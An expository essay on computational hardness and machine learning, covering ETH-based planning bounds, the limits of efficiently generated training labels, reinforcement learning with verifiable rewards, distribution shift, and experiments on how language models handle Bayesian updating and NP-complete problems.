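Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the quasipolynomial running time. Even if γ is constant, the exponent must grow at least as fast as log *K*. Dobson and colleagues show that every γ-observable world is at least γ²/9-decodable, so the lower bound applies to decodable worlds too.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is probably false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, and Anthropic then released its own paper. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), multiplied by a polynomial. He considers the hypothesis refuted, though he had not verified the proof himself. OpenAI has checked its proof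 with the program Lean. Three theorists, two of whom helped to formulate the hypothesis, agreed to examine the proof but said that their participation should not be taken as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that their verdict was still pending on 7 November.

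If the proofs are right, the lower bound for planning no longer follows, and neither does any other result that assumes the hypothesis. A slightly weaker bound may survive. A bound of the form K^(log K) comes from translating a formula with *n* variables into a planning problem of size about 2^√n. With such a translation, a polynomial-time planner would solve the formula in about 2^(c√n) steps for some constant *c*, far faster than the new algorithm. If SAT takes longer than that, planning still has no polynomial-time algorithm. The new algorithm also makes little difference to formulas of ordinary size. Taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constant factors, its exponent is smaller than *n* only for very small formulas and for those with more than 65,536 variables.

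### Recognising an easy case

An agent may be in an observable world without being able to tell that it is. Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the largest γ for a given table of observation probabilities is NP-hard. They turn any graph into such a table, so that the two beliefs that are hardest to tell apart correspond to the best cut of the graph into two large parts with few links between them. Finding that cut is known to be NP-hard.

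Decodability is easy to check. Let K(y|s) be the probability of observation *y* in state *s*, and let D(s|y) be the probability that the rule guesses *s* after *y*. The task is to choose D so as to maximise ρ, subject to

Σ K(y|s) D(s|y) ≥ ρ for every state *s*,

where the sum is over observations and the guessing probabilities for each observation add up to 1. This is a linear programme, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time, and the solution includes the guessing rule. Because observable worlds are also decodable, the check indirectly detects them as well. A world with γ = 1/2 will always have a ρ of at least 1/36, although the window is then much longer than at ρ = 1/2.

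The check requires the agent to know the probability of every observation in every state, and a trained policy normally has no table of these probabilities. A planning problem with a low ρ may also still be easy for some other reason, such as a state that changes in a completely predictable way.

### How much structure does the world supply?

The record of SAT solvers is the best evidence that people often meet structured problems. Solvers have long struggled with random formulas of a few hundred variables near the peak of difficulty, yet they can handle industrial formulas thousands of times larger. But structure helps only solvers that can use it. Williams and colleagues note that the previous generation of solvers could not solve the formulas in their table.

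The evidence for any particular explanation is weaker. The measured backdoors come from satisfiable formulas that Satz-rand solved, so a formula with no small backdoor was unlikely to be included. In large collections of industrial and artificial formulas, measures such as backdoor size and treewidth correlate only weakly with how long solvers take. Industrial formulas are also not a random sample of the world's problems. Engineers build chips out of separate modules and prefer designs they can verify, which probably makes the formulas easier.

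For planning, the case relies more on argument than on measurement. Golowich and colleagues argue that designers often can't change how a system behaves but can add more or better sensors. Dobson and colleagues make the same point about the hungry baby, whose parents can't alter its hunger but can measure how much milk it drinks. They do not estimate ρ for any real system.

Decodability is demanding because the guess must be right with probability ρ in every state, including rare ones. Suppose a closed door could hide any of a million arrangements of a room, all of which look the same from outside. Then ρ is at most one in a million, and for δ = 0.001 the window is about seven million steps. The agent's decision may still be easy if the contents of the room don't affect what it should do, but decodability doesn't capture that kind of structure.

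## What can training data teach about a problem whose answers are hard to compute?

A programmer who knows that certain formulas have low treewidth can write a solver that uses the fact. A learned policy has to pick up such regularities from examples, and in ordinary supervised training every example needs a correct answer. If the answers are slow to compute, developers look for a faster way to produce them. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that, under a standard assumption, any efficient method of generating examples with correct answers for an NP-hard problem produces examples of an easier problem.

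### Generators that know the answer

To train a policy on SAT, developers could label random formulas with a solver, but the solver may take exponential time on hard formulas. Building the answer into the formula is much faster. To make a satisfiable formula, a program picks a hidden assignment and keeps only the random clauses that the assignment satisfies. To make an unsatisfiable formula, it picks three variables, includes all eight possible clauses on them, and mixes them with random clauses. The program runs in polynomial time, and every label is correct.

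The result applies to any generator of this kind. It involves coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs, just as NP is the class whose "yes" answers do. Most theorists believe that SAT is not in coNP, because nobody knows of a kind of proof that is always short for formulas with no solution. This is the conjecture NP ≠ coNP, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

Let *G* be a polynomial-time program that turns random bits *r* into an input *x* and its correct label. The task is to label the inputs that *G* can produce.

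1. If the answer for *x* is yes, some *r* makes *G* output *x* with the label "yes". Anyone can run *G* on *r* to confirm this, so *r* is a short proof of the answer.
2. If the answer is no, some *r* makes *G* output *x* with the label "no", and this *r* is a short proof too.
3. The task is therefore in both NP and coNP.
4. If the task were NP-hard, a polynomial-time translation would turn every formula into an input that *G* can produce, with the same answer. The random bits behind each "no" would then prove that the formula is unsatisfiable, and NP would equal coNP.

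The proof requires only that *r* exists, not that anyone can find it from *x*. So if NP ≠ coNP, no efficient generator of correctly labelled examples can cover an NP-hard problem. Developers sometimes start from a few examples that a solver has labelled and randomly alter them in ways that preserve the answer. The same argument applies to these altered examples, because the stored examples and the random alterations together certify each new label.

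The SAT generator makes the task much easier. Fifty variables give 19,600 possible triples, so a policy can quickly check whether any three variables appear in all eight clauses. This policy will label every generated formula correctly, but it will wrongly call an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable if the contradiction has any other form.

The satisfiable formulas also reveal something about their hidden assignments. There are eight ways to place the "nots" in a clause, and the hidden assignment satisfies seven of them. In those seven clauses, 12 of the 21 parts agree with the hidden assignment. At 4.27 clauses per variable, a typical variable appears about 13 times. Guessing that a variable is true if it appears more often without "not", and false if it appears more often with it, recovers its hidden value about 70% of the time.

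In the extreme case, every efficient generator produces data that a trivial rule can classify. Theorists have constructed problems that have infinitely many "yes" inputs, but no infinite set of those inputs is in NP. The inputs that an efficient generator labels "yes" form a set in NP, so for such a problem there can be only finitely many of them. Beyond some length, every example from the generator is labeled "no", and a policy that always outputs "no" classifies all the longer examples correctly while missing infinitely many "yes" inputs. SAT is not this extreme, because its satisfiable formulas form an infinite set in NP.

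### The query-containment experiment

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster tested a common way of generating data on conjunctive query containment, an NP-complete problem about databases. A conjunctive query is a list of conditions joined by "and". For example, query A might return everyone who follows someone who follows them back, and query B everyone who follows someone. In any database, A's results are a subset of B's, so A is contained in B. In general, the first query is contained in the second exactly when we can match the second query's variables to the first's so that every condition in the second becomes a condition in the first. Checking a proposed match is quick, but the number of possible matches grows exponentially.

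Yehuda and colleagues produced their data by sampling and augmentation, which means altering existing examples to make new ones. The model appeared to learn well when tested on data of this kind, but they report that its accuracy dropped by up to 30% on inputs that represented the real problem.

This is one experiment on one problem, and distribution shift can cause a similar drop in accuracy on problems that are easy to solve. The theorem limits which examples a fast generator can supply, but a policy might still correctly answer inputs the generator can't produce. The experiment does show that the usual test can be badly misleading. Testing the model only on the generator's output would have overestimated its accuracy, and a larger test set from the same generator would not have revealed the mistake. Yehuda and colleagues describe the choice of training data as a catch-22 between a small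 amount from the right problem and a large amount from an easier one.

### An easier problem can still be hard

A problem in both NP and coNP need not have a fast solution. Suppose a generator tosses a coin to choose between primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and primes that leave 3. It then multiplies two random primes of the chosen kind, and the policy has to determine from the product which kind was used. Dividing the product by 4 doesn't help, because the remainder is 1 either way, as with 5 × 13 = 65 and 7 × 11 = 77.

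The generator can label billions of examples correctly with very little computation, and each label can be proved using the two primes. But when the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to answer without factoring the product. If there is none, a policy that runs in polynomial time will do little better than a coin toss, however many examples it trains on. The theorem rules out NP-hardness as a source of difficulty, but it doesn't rule out this one.

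### Finding a good policy

Training can also fail when a fast and accurate policy exists. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, such as a string of 128 bits. A program that contains the key can compute the function quickly, but no polynomial-time program without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. A network with the key in its weights could be right on every input. But no efficient learner can find such a policy from examples, as Valiant observed in 1984. If a learner could predict new outputs noticeably better than chance, it could distinguish the function from coin tosses. Trying every 128-bit key instead, at a billion per second, would take about 10²² years.

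In this case the difficulty is in training, whereas for an NP-hard rule no fast policy exists. More computing time or data during training could help with the first difficulty but not the second.

More data can sometimes replace computing time. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, show this with a family of functions, one for each SAT formula φ with *n* variables. Each function takes a formula and a position *i* as input. If the formula is φ, the function outputs the *i*th bit of the first satisfying assignment for φ, written in a redundant code, or of a string of zeros if φ has no solution. For any other formula it outputs 0.

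A learner with unlimited time can identify the function from one example containing φ, then solve φ and predict every output. A fast learner can't do this, but after a number of examples proportional to *n* it has seen most of the coded bits and can predict accurately without solving φ. Blanc and colleagues prove that if fast randomised programs cannot solve every problem in NP, no polynomial-time learner can succeed with only about log *n* examples. The additional examples give the learner the result of a computation it could not have done itself. Whoever produced them already had that result, either from solving the formula or from building it around a known solution.

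### Learning from checks alone

Reinforcement learning appears to avoid the problem of labels. A policy for SAT can propose an assignment, and a program can give a reward of 1 if the assignment makes the formula true. Nobody needs to know the answer beforehand, so the formulas can come from any source. Developers have widely used this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train language models since 2025, mainly on mathematics and programming problems.

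Checking assignments gives a training signal only on satisfiable formulas. To earn a reward on an unsatisfiable one, the policy would have to write a proof, and for random formulas above the peak of difficulty, the usual kind of proof is almost always exponentially long. Rewarding the answer "unsatisfiable" without a proof would require the correct label.

Even on satisfiable formulas, the policy learns only when it sometimes succeeds. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the policy gives answer *y* to problem *x*, and let R(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. The basic training method changes the weights in the direction

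E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)],

where E is the average over problems and over the policy's own answers. Failed answers have R = 0 and contribute nothing. GRPO, the method that the company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model in 2025, gives the policy several attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the problem provides no signal. The same is true if they all succeed.

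| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.99997 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000016 |
| 1 in 2⁵⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last row corresponds to guessing at random on a formula with fifty variables and a single solution. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards problems where all attempts succeed or all fail, and samples others to replace them.

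A policy can still get better at a problem it has never solved if that problem shares some structure with easier ones, because training on the easier problems changes the same weights. Developers can then raise the difficulty gradually, so that the policy always solves some of its problems. If the solution to a formula has nothing in common with anything the policy has learned, the policy will find it only by luck.

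The experimental evidence is mixed on how far this process goes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared language models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models solved as many or more when each had a large number of attempts, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more likely. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) trained for longer on a wider range of tasks and reported success on some problems that the original model had failed at on every attempt. The two results are compatible, because a model that fails hundreds of times may still have a small chance of success, and practice on related problems may increase that chance.

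### A disputed proof about human-like behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They said they had proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. Their proof concerns an idealised engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program, within a given length limit, that chooses human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in some situation, chance is 1%, so the program doesn't have to be very good.

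The proof uses the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. We receive samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels. We are guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and we must decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her task, we could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. A score clearly above chance would mean that the first case holds.

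Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any samplable distribution, while Dr. Ingenia's come from human behaviour. A method might learn from human behaviour but fail on other distributions. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every samplable distribution, which theorists have accepted, under standard assumptions, since the 1980s.

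To illustrate the gap, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. None of the mathematics changes, so the proof would show that learning to classify these images is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. The same substitution works for deciding whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Image networks also have designs that suit natural pictures, and a proof about a particular kind of data would have to account for such advantages.

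One possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms by hand, including cryptographic ones whose results look random. If the data include those results, some human behaviour would be impossible to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this would prove much. People need pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may become easy if the data include the written steps. Leaving out the steps or a secret key makes the task impossible to learn, but it also makes the task unnatural.

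Van Rooij has emphasised that the proof considers only samplable distributions, which are less extreme than arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this condition is still too weak, since it allows data full of strings that no person would ever produce. Despite this dispute, cognitive scientists who accept the theorem still argued in 2026 that existing AI systems can't have people's general abilities, because developers built them in months or years. In Radboud University's account of their 2026 work, van Rooij and Guest compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood their cause. This is an objection to using the models to explain the mind, and it doesn't depend on whether learning is tractable.

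Guerzhoy's objection to the proof is convincing, because a problem can be hard over a family of distributions but easy for one distribution in that family. The objection doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does.

### What samplability changes

Restricting data to samplable distributions makes some learning problems much easier, though it can't in general do what van Rooij's critics or defenders might want. In the standard theory, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner receives inputs from an unknown distribution, labelled by an unknown function from a known class. With probability at least two thirds, it must find a rule whose error rate on that distribution is at most ε. It must do this for every distribution, including ones that no efficient program can sample.

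In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) construct a class of functions that takes exponentially many examples to learn under the standard definition, but only polynomially many examples and polynomial time if the distribution is samplable. This result depends on no unproved conjecture. The construction uses a very large set *H* of inputs that is *evasive*, meaning that an efficient sampler can store and output a limited number of its members but almost never produces any others. The functions in the class can take any values on *H* and are 0 everywhere else.

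If the examples came uniformly from *H*, a learner would have to see a large part of *H*, since knowing the value at one member doesn't help predict the others. With samplable data, the learner can memorise the examples it sees and answer 0 for everything else. The few members of *H* that the sampler has stored soon appear in the data, and the rest are too rare to add much error. Suppose inputs have 100 bits, the sampler is a circuit with 1,000 gates, and ε is 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, this learner needs about 10⁸ examples. Under the standard definition, with an *H* of 2⁵⁰ members, any learner would need about 10¹⁷.

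Blanc and colleagues show that evasive sets exist by choosing *H* at random. Any one sampler is extremely unlikely to often produce many different members of a random set. Circuits of a given size are few enough that, with positive probability, a single random *H* evades all of them.

The functions in this class generally require exponentially large circuits, so no fast policy could compute them. For functions that a fast policy can compute, the result assumes that one-way functions exist and that some evasive set has a fast membership test, so that a program can recognise its members but not produce many of them. Proving the second assumption would also prove P ≠ NP. Blanc and colleagues show that this assumption holds when all programs can consult the same random function, which is evidence for it but not a proof.

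Samplability doesn't make pseudorandom functions learnable, since they remain unlearnable even when the inputs are uniformly random bits, which any computer can generate. Blanc and colleagues therefore treat samplability as a minimum requirement for realistic data and call for a better understanding of what other structure such data has.

They also prove, again without any conjecture, that a larger sampler can make learning much harder. For any size *s* that is at least the input length *n*, some class needs only polynomially many examples when the sampler has *s* gates, but exponentially many when it may have about *s* × *n* × log *s*. With *n* = 100 and *s* = 1,000, the larger sampler has about a million gates. A learner that memorises a few members of an evasive set can therefore score almost perfectly on data from the smaller sampler without learning anything about the rest of the set.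 If a larger sampler later supplies the other members, and their correct labels are as likely to be 1 as 0, the learner's default answer of 0 will be wrong on about half of them.

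## How does training decide which inputs a policy gets wrong?

Like the learner that memorises part of an evasive set, any trained policy can score well in training and still fail on rare inputs, because training minimises the average loss. An error adds little to that average if the input seldom occurs or if the loss function penalises the error only slightly.

### The averaged objective

Let y_φ(x) be the policy's answer to the input *x* when its weights are φ, and let f(y; x) be the loss from answering *y*, as before. Training looks for the weights that minimise

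E[f(y_φ(x); x)],

where E is the average over the training distribution. On a single input, the policy falls short of the best answer, y*(x), by

gap(x) = f(y_φ(x); x) − f(y*(x); x).

The second term doesn't depend on the weights, so the weights that minimise the average loss also minimise the average gap. A policy with unlimited capacity could bring the gap to zero on every input. If the premises of the earlier argument hold, no polynomial-size network can do that for an NP-hard rule, so training has to trade a larger gap on some inputs for a smaller gap on others.

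A policy that outputs the same probability of rain every day shows how training trades errors on some inputs against errors on others. On ordinary days, which make up 99% of training, the correct probability is 0.2. On the other 1%, when there is a storm warning, it is 0.9. If the loss is squared error, the best single output is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.207. The policy is off by 0.007 on ordinary days and by 0.693 on days with a warning. If the two kinds of day were equally common, it would output 0.55 and be off by 0.35 on both.

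Developers can get the same answer of 0.55 without changing the data by counting errors on warning days 99 times as heavily. So an input's influence on the weights depends on its frequency multiplied by its importance in the training loss. That loss may not reflect how much each error matters when the policy is used. If a missed storm costs lives but the loss counts all squared errors equally, training still produces 0.207.

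A limited training sample may also contain no examples of a rare type of input. If a type makes up 0.1% of the training distribution, a sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. The policy's answers to inputs of that type then depend entirely on what it learned from other types.

### The amortisation gap

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much accuracy a network loses by serving many inputs with one set of weights. A variational autoencoder is a model in which a few hidden variables *z* generate each image *x*. Computing the exact posterior p(z | x) is intractable, so an encoder network maps each image to an approximation q(z | x), usually a separate bell curve for each hidden variable. The score of an approximation is

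L[q] = log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if *q* equals the true posterior and positive otherwise. Let q* be the best approximation of the same form for one particular image, which a program can look for by optimising on that image alone. The encoder's total shortfall then splits into two parts:

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

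The part before the plus sign is the approximation gap, which arises because bell curves can't match every posterior. The part after it is the amortisation gap, which is the extra error from using one encoder for all images instead of optimising for each image.

| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Amortisation gap as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
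| Items of clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

The amortisation gap accounts for more of the shortfall on the harder datasets, although the figures for photographs come from only 100 images. Distribution shift can't explain this, since Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps on images from the training set. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap from 4.22 to 3.09 for clothing and from 1.34 to 1.11 for digits. But *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity overfits the training images and does worse on new ones.

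### How far errors can grow under distribution shift

Let P(x) be the probability of an input in training and Q(x) its probability in use. Let *B* be the set of inputs that the policy gets wrong, and let *e* be their total probability in training. If no input is more than *C* times as likely in use as in training, then Q(x) ≤ C P(x) for every *x*. Adding this up over the inputs in *B* gives

Q(B) = Σ Q(x) ≤ C Σ P(x) = Ce.

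The error rate in use is therefore at most *C* times the error rate in training. The same argument applies to the average of any loss that is never negative.

The bound can be exact. The table below assumes that the policy always errs on one type of input and never on any other, and that the mix of inputs within each type stays the same.

| Share of the type in training | Share in use | Smallest possible *C* | Error rate in training | Error rate in use |
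|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 200 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 0 | 20% | None | 0 | 20% |

In the last row no finite *C* exists, because some inputs in use never occur in training. The policy can be perfect in training and wrong on all of them. Training also tends to leave errors on inputs with a small P(x). The bound is weakest for these inputs because their share can grow the most.

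If a policy answers 3,000 test inputs from the training distribution without a mistake, developers can conclude with 95% confidence that *e* is below about 0.1%. With *C* = 200, this guarantees only that the error rate in use is below about 20%.

A shift that looks small can also have a huge *C*. Suppose each input consists of 100 independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.5 in training and 0.6 in use. The all-ones input is then (0.6/0.5)¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, times as likely in use. The bound is therefore uninformative unless *e* is below one in 83 million, even though the policy's actual error rate might hardly change.

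Developers who know what inputs the policy will face can limit *C* in advance. If they draw at least a fraction λ of the training inputs from the distribution in use, Q, then the training distribution P satisfies P(x) ≥ λQ(x), and *C* is at most 1/λ, or 20 for a 5% share. The universal distribution gives every computable source a share, but a source that takes a *k*-bit program to describe gets only about 2⁻ᵏ. For a 40-bit program, *C* could be as large as a trillion. In tasks with many steps, Q also depends on the policy, since each mistake can change the inputs that follow.

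### How people learn to infer

In some experiments people often give too little weight to prior probabilities, and in others they give too little weight to new evidence. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that both errors arise because people learn a function that maps questions directly to probabilities. In their account, the learning objective is averaged over the questions people face, so the function's limited capacity goes mostly to the kinds of question they usually face.

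*Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) describes in detail an experiment with 201 participants. A wheel of fortune selected one of two urns, someone drew a ball from it, and participants judged which urn the ball had come from. For one group, the wheel was more informative than the ball, because it favoured one urn with probability 0.7 to 0.9 while the two urns had nearly the same mix of colours. The other group had a nearly even wheel and urns with very different mixes. After 80 trials, both groups answered the same test questions.

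Dasgupta fitted their answers with the equation

log posterior odds = α_P × log prior odds + α_L × log likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio compares how probable the ball's colour is under each urn. Bayes' theorem requires both weights to be 1. The table also gives the weights for small neural networks that Dasgupta trained on the trials the participants had seen.

| Practice trials | People: prior | People: evidence | Networks: prior | Networks: evidence |
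|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative wheel | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Informative urns | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

If the wheel favours the left urn with probability 0.8 and the ball favours the right urn equally strongly, Bayes' theorem gives the left urn a probability of 50%. The fitted weights imply that, in this case, people who had practised with an informative wheel would answer about 56% and the others about 45%. Practice therefore had a modest effect on people. It had a much larger effect on the networks, probably because they, unlike the participants, had little other experience to draw on.

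A network's capacity also affects its errors. In simulations of earlier urn experiments, a network with two hidden units underweighted the evidence much as people do, while one with eight gave almost exactly the Bayesian answers.

A policy can also learn to ignore information that never varies in training. In a well-known problem, 15% of a city's cabs are Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Green. The probability that the witness is correct is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 0.41. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Green, it would be 0.96. A policy trained only on the first city can answer perfectly without using the share of Green cabs, but such a policy will still answer 0.41 in the second. In Dasgupta's simulations, networks trained with a single base rate ignored base rates, while networks trained with two took some account of them. Similarly,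 Fischhoff and colleagues had found that people were more sensitive to the base rate when each of them saw two different ones.

Dasgupta also tested networks on questions whose correct answers had a different distribution from those in training. The networks' answers had a correlation of 0.78 with the correct ones on the familiar distribution and 0.14 on the unfamiliar one. The shift was fairly mild, since no correct answer was more than four times as common in the test as in training. If the questions were otherwise alike, the average loss rose at most fourfold, even though the networks' answers were now only weakly correlated with the correct ones.

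### Networks that match the ideal rule in training

Training can bring a network very close to the ideal rule when the problems are simple and the network is large enough. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on fourteen kinds of task, such as predicting the tosses of a biased coin or choosing between two slot machines. Each episode had 20 steps and a new coin or pair of machines, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. This procedure, called meta-learning, rewards a network for adapting quickly to each new task.

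Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks for which they could compute the ideal behaviour exactly. The trained networks' predictions and winnings were almost identical to those of an ideal Bayesian agent, and repeated training runs converged on the same behaviour. They note that this result depends on the network being able to represent the ideal policy and on training finding it, and that these conditions may fail in more complex cases.

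Even a network that meets both conditions is ideal only for its training distribution, which serves as its prior. If every bias of the coin is equally likely in training, the ideal prediction after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After three heads in a row, the network therefore predicts another head with probability 0.8. If it is used where nearly all coins are fair, the right probability is close to 0.5. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents behave in new situations as if they knew exactly how uncertain to be, so the network's predictions will be no more cautious for unfamiliar coins.

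### Teaching language models to update

Developers train language models on text from so many sources that nobody can write down the prior this training implies. Evidence also suggests that the models do not update consistently. *Everything Is Prediction*, which interprets machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that language models only partly pass tests of whether their predictions could come from a Bayesian agent. For example, reordering the examples in a prompt can change the prediction, even when order should be irrelevant.

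*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with an exact Bayesian calculation. A model had to recommend one of three flights to a simulated user, who then revealed their choice. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and there were 624 possible sets of preferences. After each of five rounds, the researchers tested the model on new sets of flights. The Bayesian program's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five, where guessing gives 33%. The best of the eight language models, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%, and several barely improved after the first round. Human participants improved from 39% to 47%.

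The models did much better at first with real people choosing the flights than with simulated users, but they still did not improve from round to round. Qiu and colleagues attribute the better start to people's predictable preferences, such as for cheap flights, whereas the simulated users were as likely to want expensive flights as cheap ones. A model that has learned what travellers usually want can do well with typical customers without learning to update its beliefs, and it will make most of its errors with customers who have unusual tastes.

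The researchers then trained three smaller models further on conversations between simulated users and an assistant. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user preferred. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, the assistant recommended the Bayesian program's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after the final round, in per cent. None of the models received further training on hotels or shopping.

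| Model | Further training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
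| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The models learned more from training on Bayesian guesses, some of which were wrong, than from training on correct answers. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences that the learner can't yet infer, so it is partly noise, whereas the Bayesian guess depends only on the evidence so far.

The skill transferred well to hotels, where the gain from Bayesian teaching was about two thirds to three quarters of the gain on flights. It also transferred to shopping for real products, where a Bayesian program is hard to write, though models trained directly on shopping did better. When flights had up to eight features instead of four, the taught models fell only moderately further behind the Bayesian program. With human users, the taught models outperformed the program, because it wrongly assumed that people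 always choose according to their stated preferences.

All of these tasks, however, involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices. The experiments don't test whether a model taught on flights would also update correctly on a medical test result or an unreliable witness's testimony. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether the method would help larger models or those trained to reason in words before answering.

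## What happens when trained models meet harder instances than they were trained on?

Developers often train a system on small problems, whose answers take little compute to find, and then use it on larger ones. Researchers studied this shift in specialised networks before they studied it in language models. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained a network called NeuroSAT to classify random formulas as satisfiable or not. It could solve much larger and harder formulas than it had trained on if it ran for more iterations, but it could not compete with standard solvers. Other groups worked on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019), networks trained on 20, 50 or 100 cities found nearly optimal routes through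 the same number of cities, but none stayed close to optimal on large instances of up to 500 cities. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020) called for designs that transfer from small instances to large ones, because training directly on large ones takes too long.

A language model's training text contains puzzles of many kinds and sizes, and outsiders can't tell which. Experimenters therefore raise the size or difficulty of a problem and check whether accuracy falls. It has fallen in nearly every such experiment since 2025, though usually at a larger size or greater difficulty for newer models and for models that write out more steps or run code. There is weaker evidence that models fail specifically where search is hardest. Accuracy may fall because the problem is intractable, but it can also fall because the calculation is long, the wording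 is unfamiliar or the test is faulty.

### Hard and easy versions of the same problem

In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) paired twelve NP-complete problems with polynomial-time problems in the same setting to isolate the effect of intractability. For example, deciding whether three colours are enough to give linked nodes in a network different colours is NP-complete, but deciding whether two are enough takes linear time. Each of twelve language models wrote one Python program for each problem statement. A program had to pass every test, including some on large or borderline cases.

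On average, the models solved 35.4% of the NP-complete statements and 63.8% of the polynomial-time ones. Every model did worse on the NP-complete statements. The table gives the percentages for four of the models.

| Model | NP-complete problems | Polynomial-time problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.4 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.6 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.3 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.4 | 43.5 |

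This is not necessarily a direct effect of NP-hardness, because the models only had to write a program, and an exponential-time program can still pass if the test cases are small enough. The researchers also ran their own reference programs on every test, so at least one program could solve each test.

In one comparison, giving the models' programs ten times as long to run raised accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. This suggests that slowness wasn't the main problem, but only weakly, because a program that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only about three more variables in ten times as long. The kinds of failure are more informative. On the NP-complete problems, 44.1% of failures were runtime errors, and nearly half of those came from malformed or truncated code, so about a fifth of all failures had nothing to do with the choice of algorithm.

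Wording also had a large effect. Another language model rewrote the problem statements to remove textbook cues, for instance by moving a problem to a new real-world scenario, while automatic checks ensured that the answers stayed the same. Rewriting lowered accuracy on the polynomial-time problems by 29.6 points, which is more than the original 24.6-point gap between them and the NP-complete problems in this comparison. Accuracy on the NP-complete problems fell by 19.5 points, so the gap narrowed to 14.5. The drops are partly a result of the method, because the rewriting continued until a panel of four models failed. Ordinary changes of wording would probably lower accuracy less.

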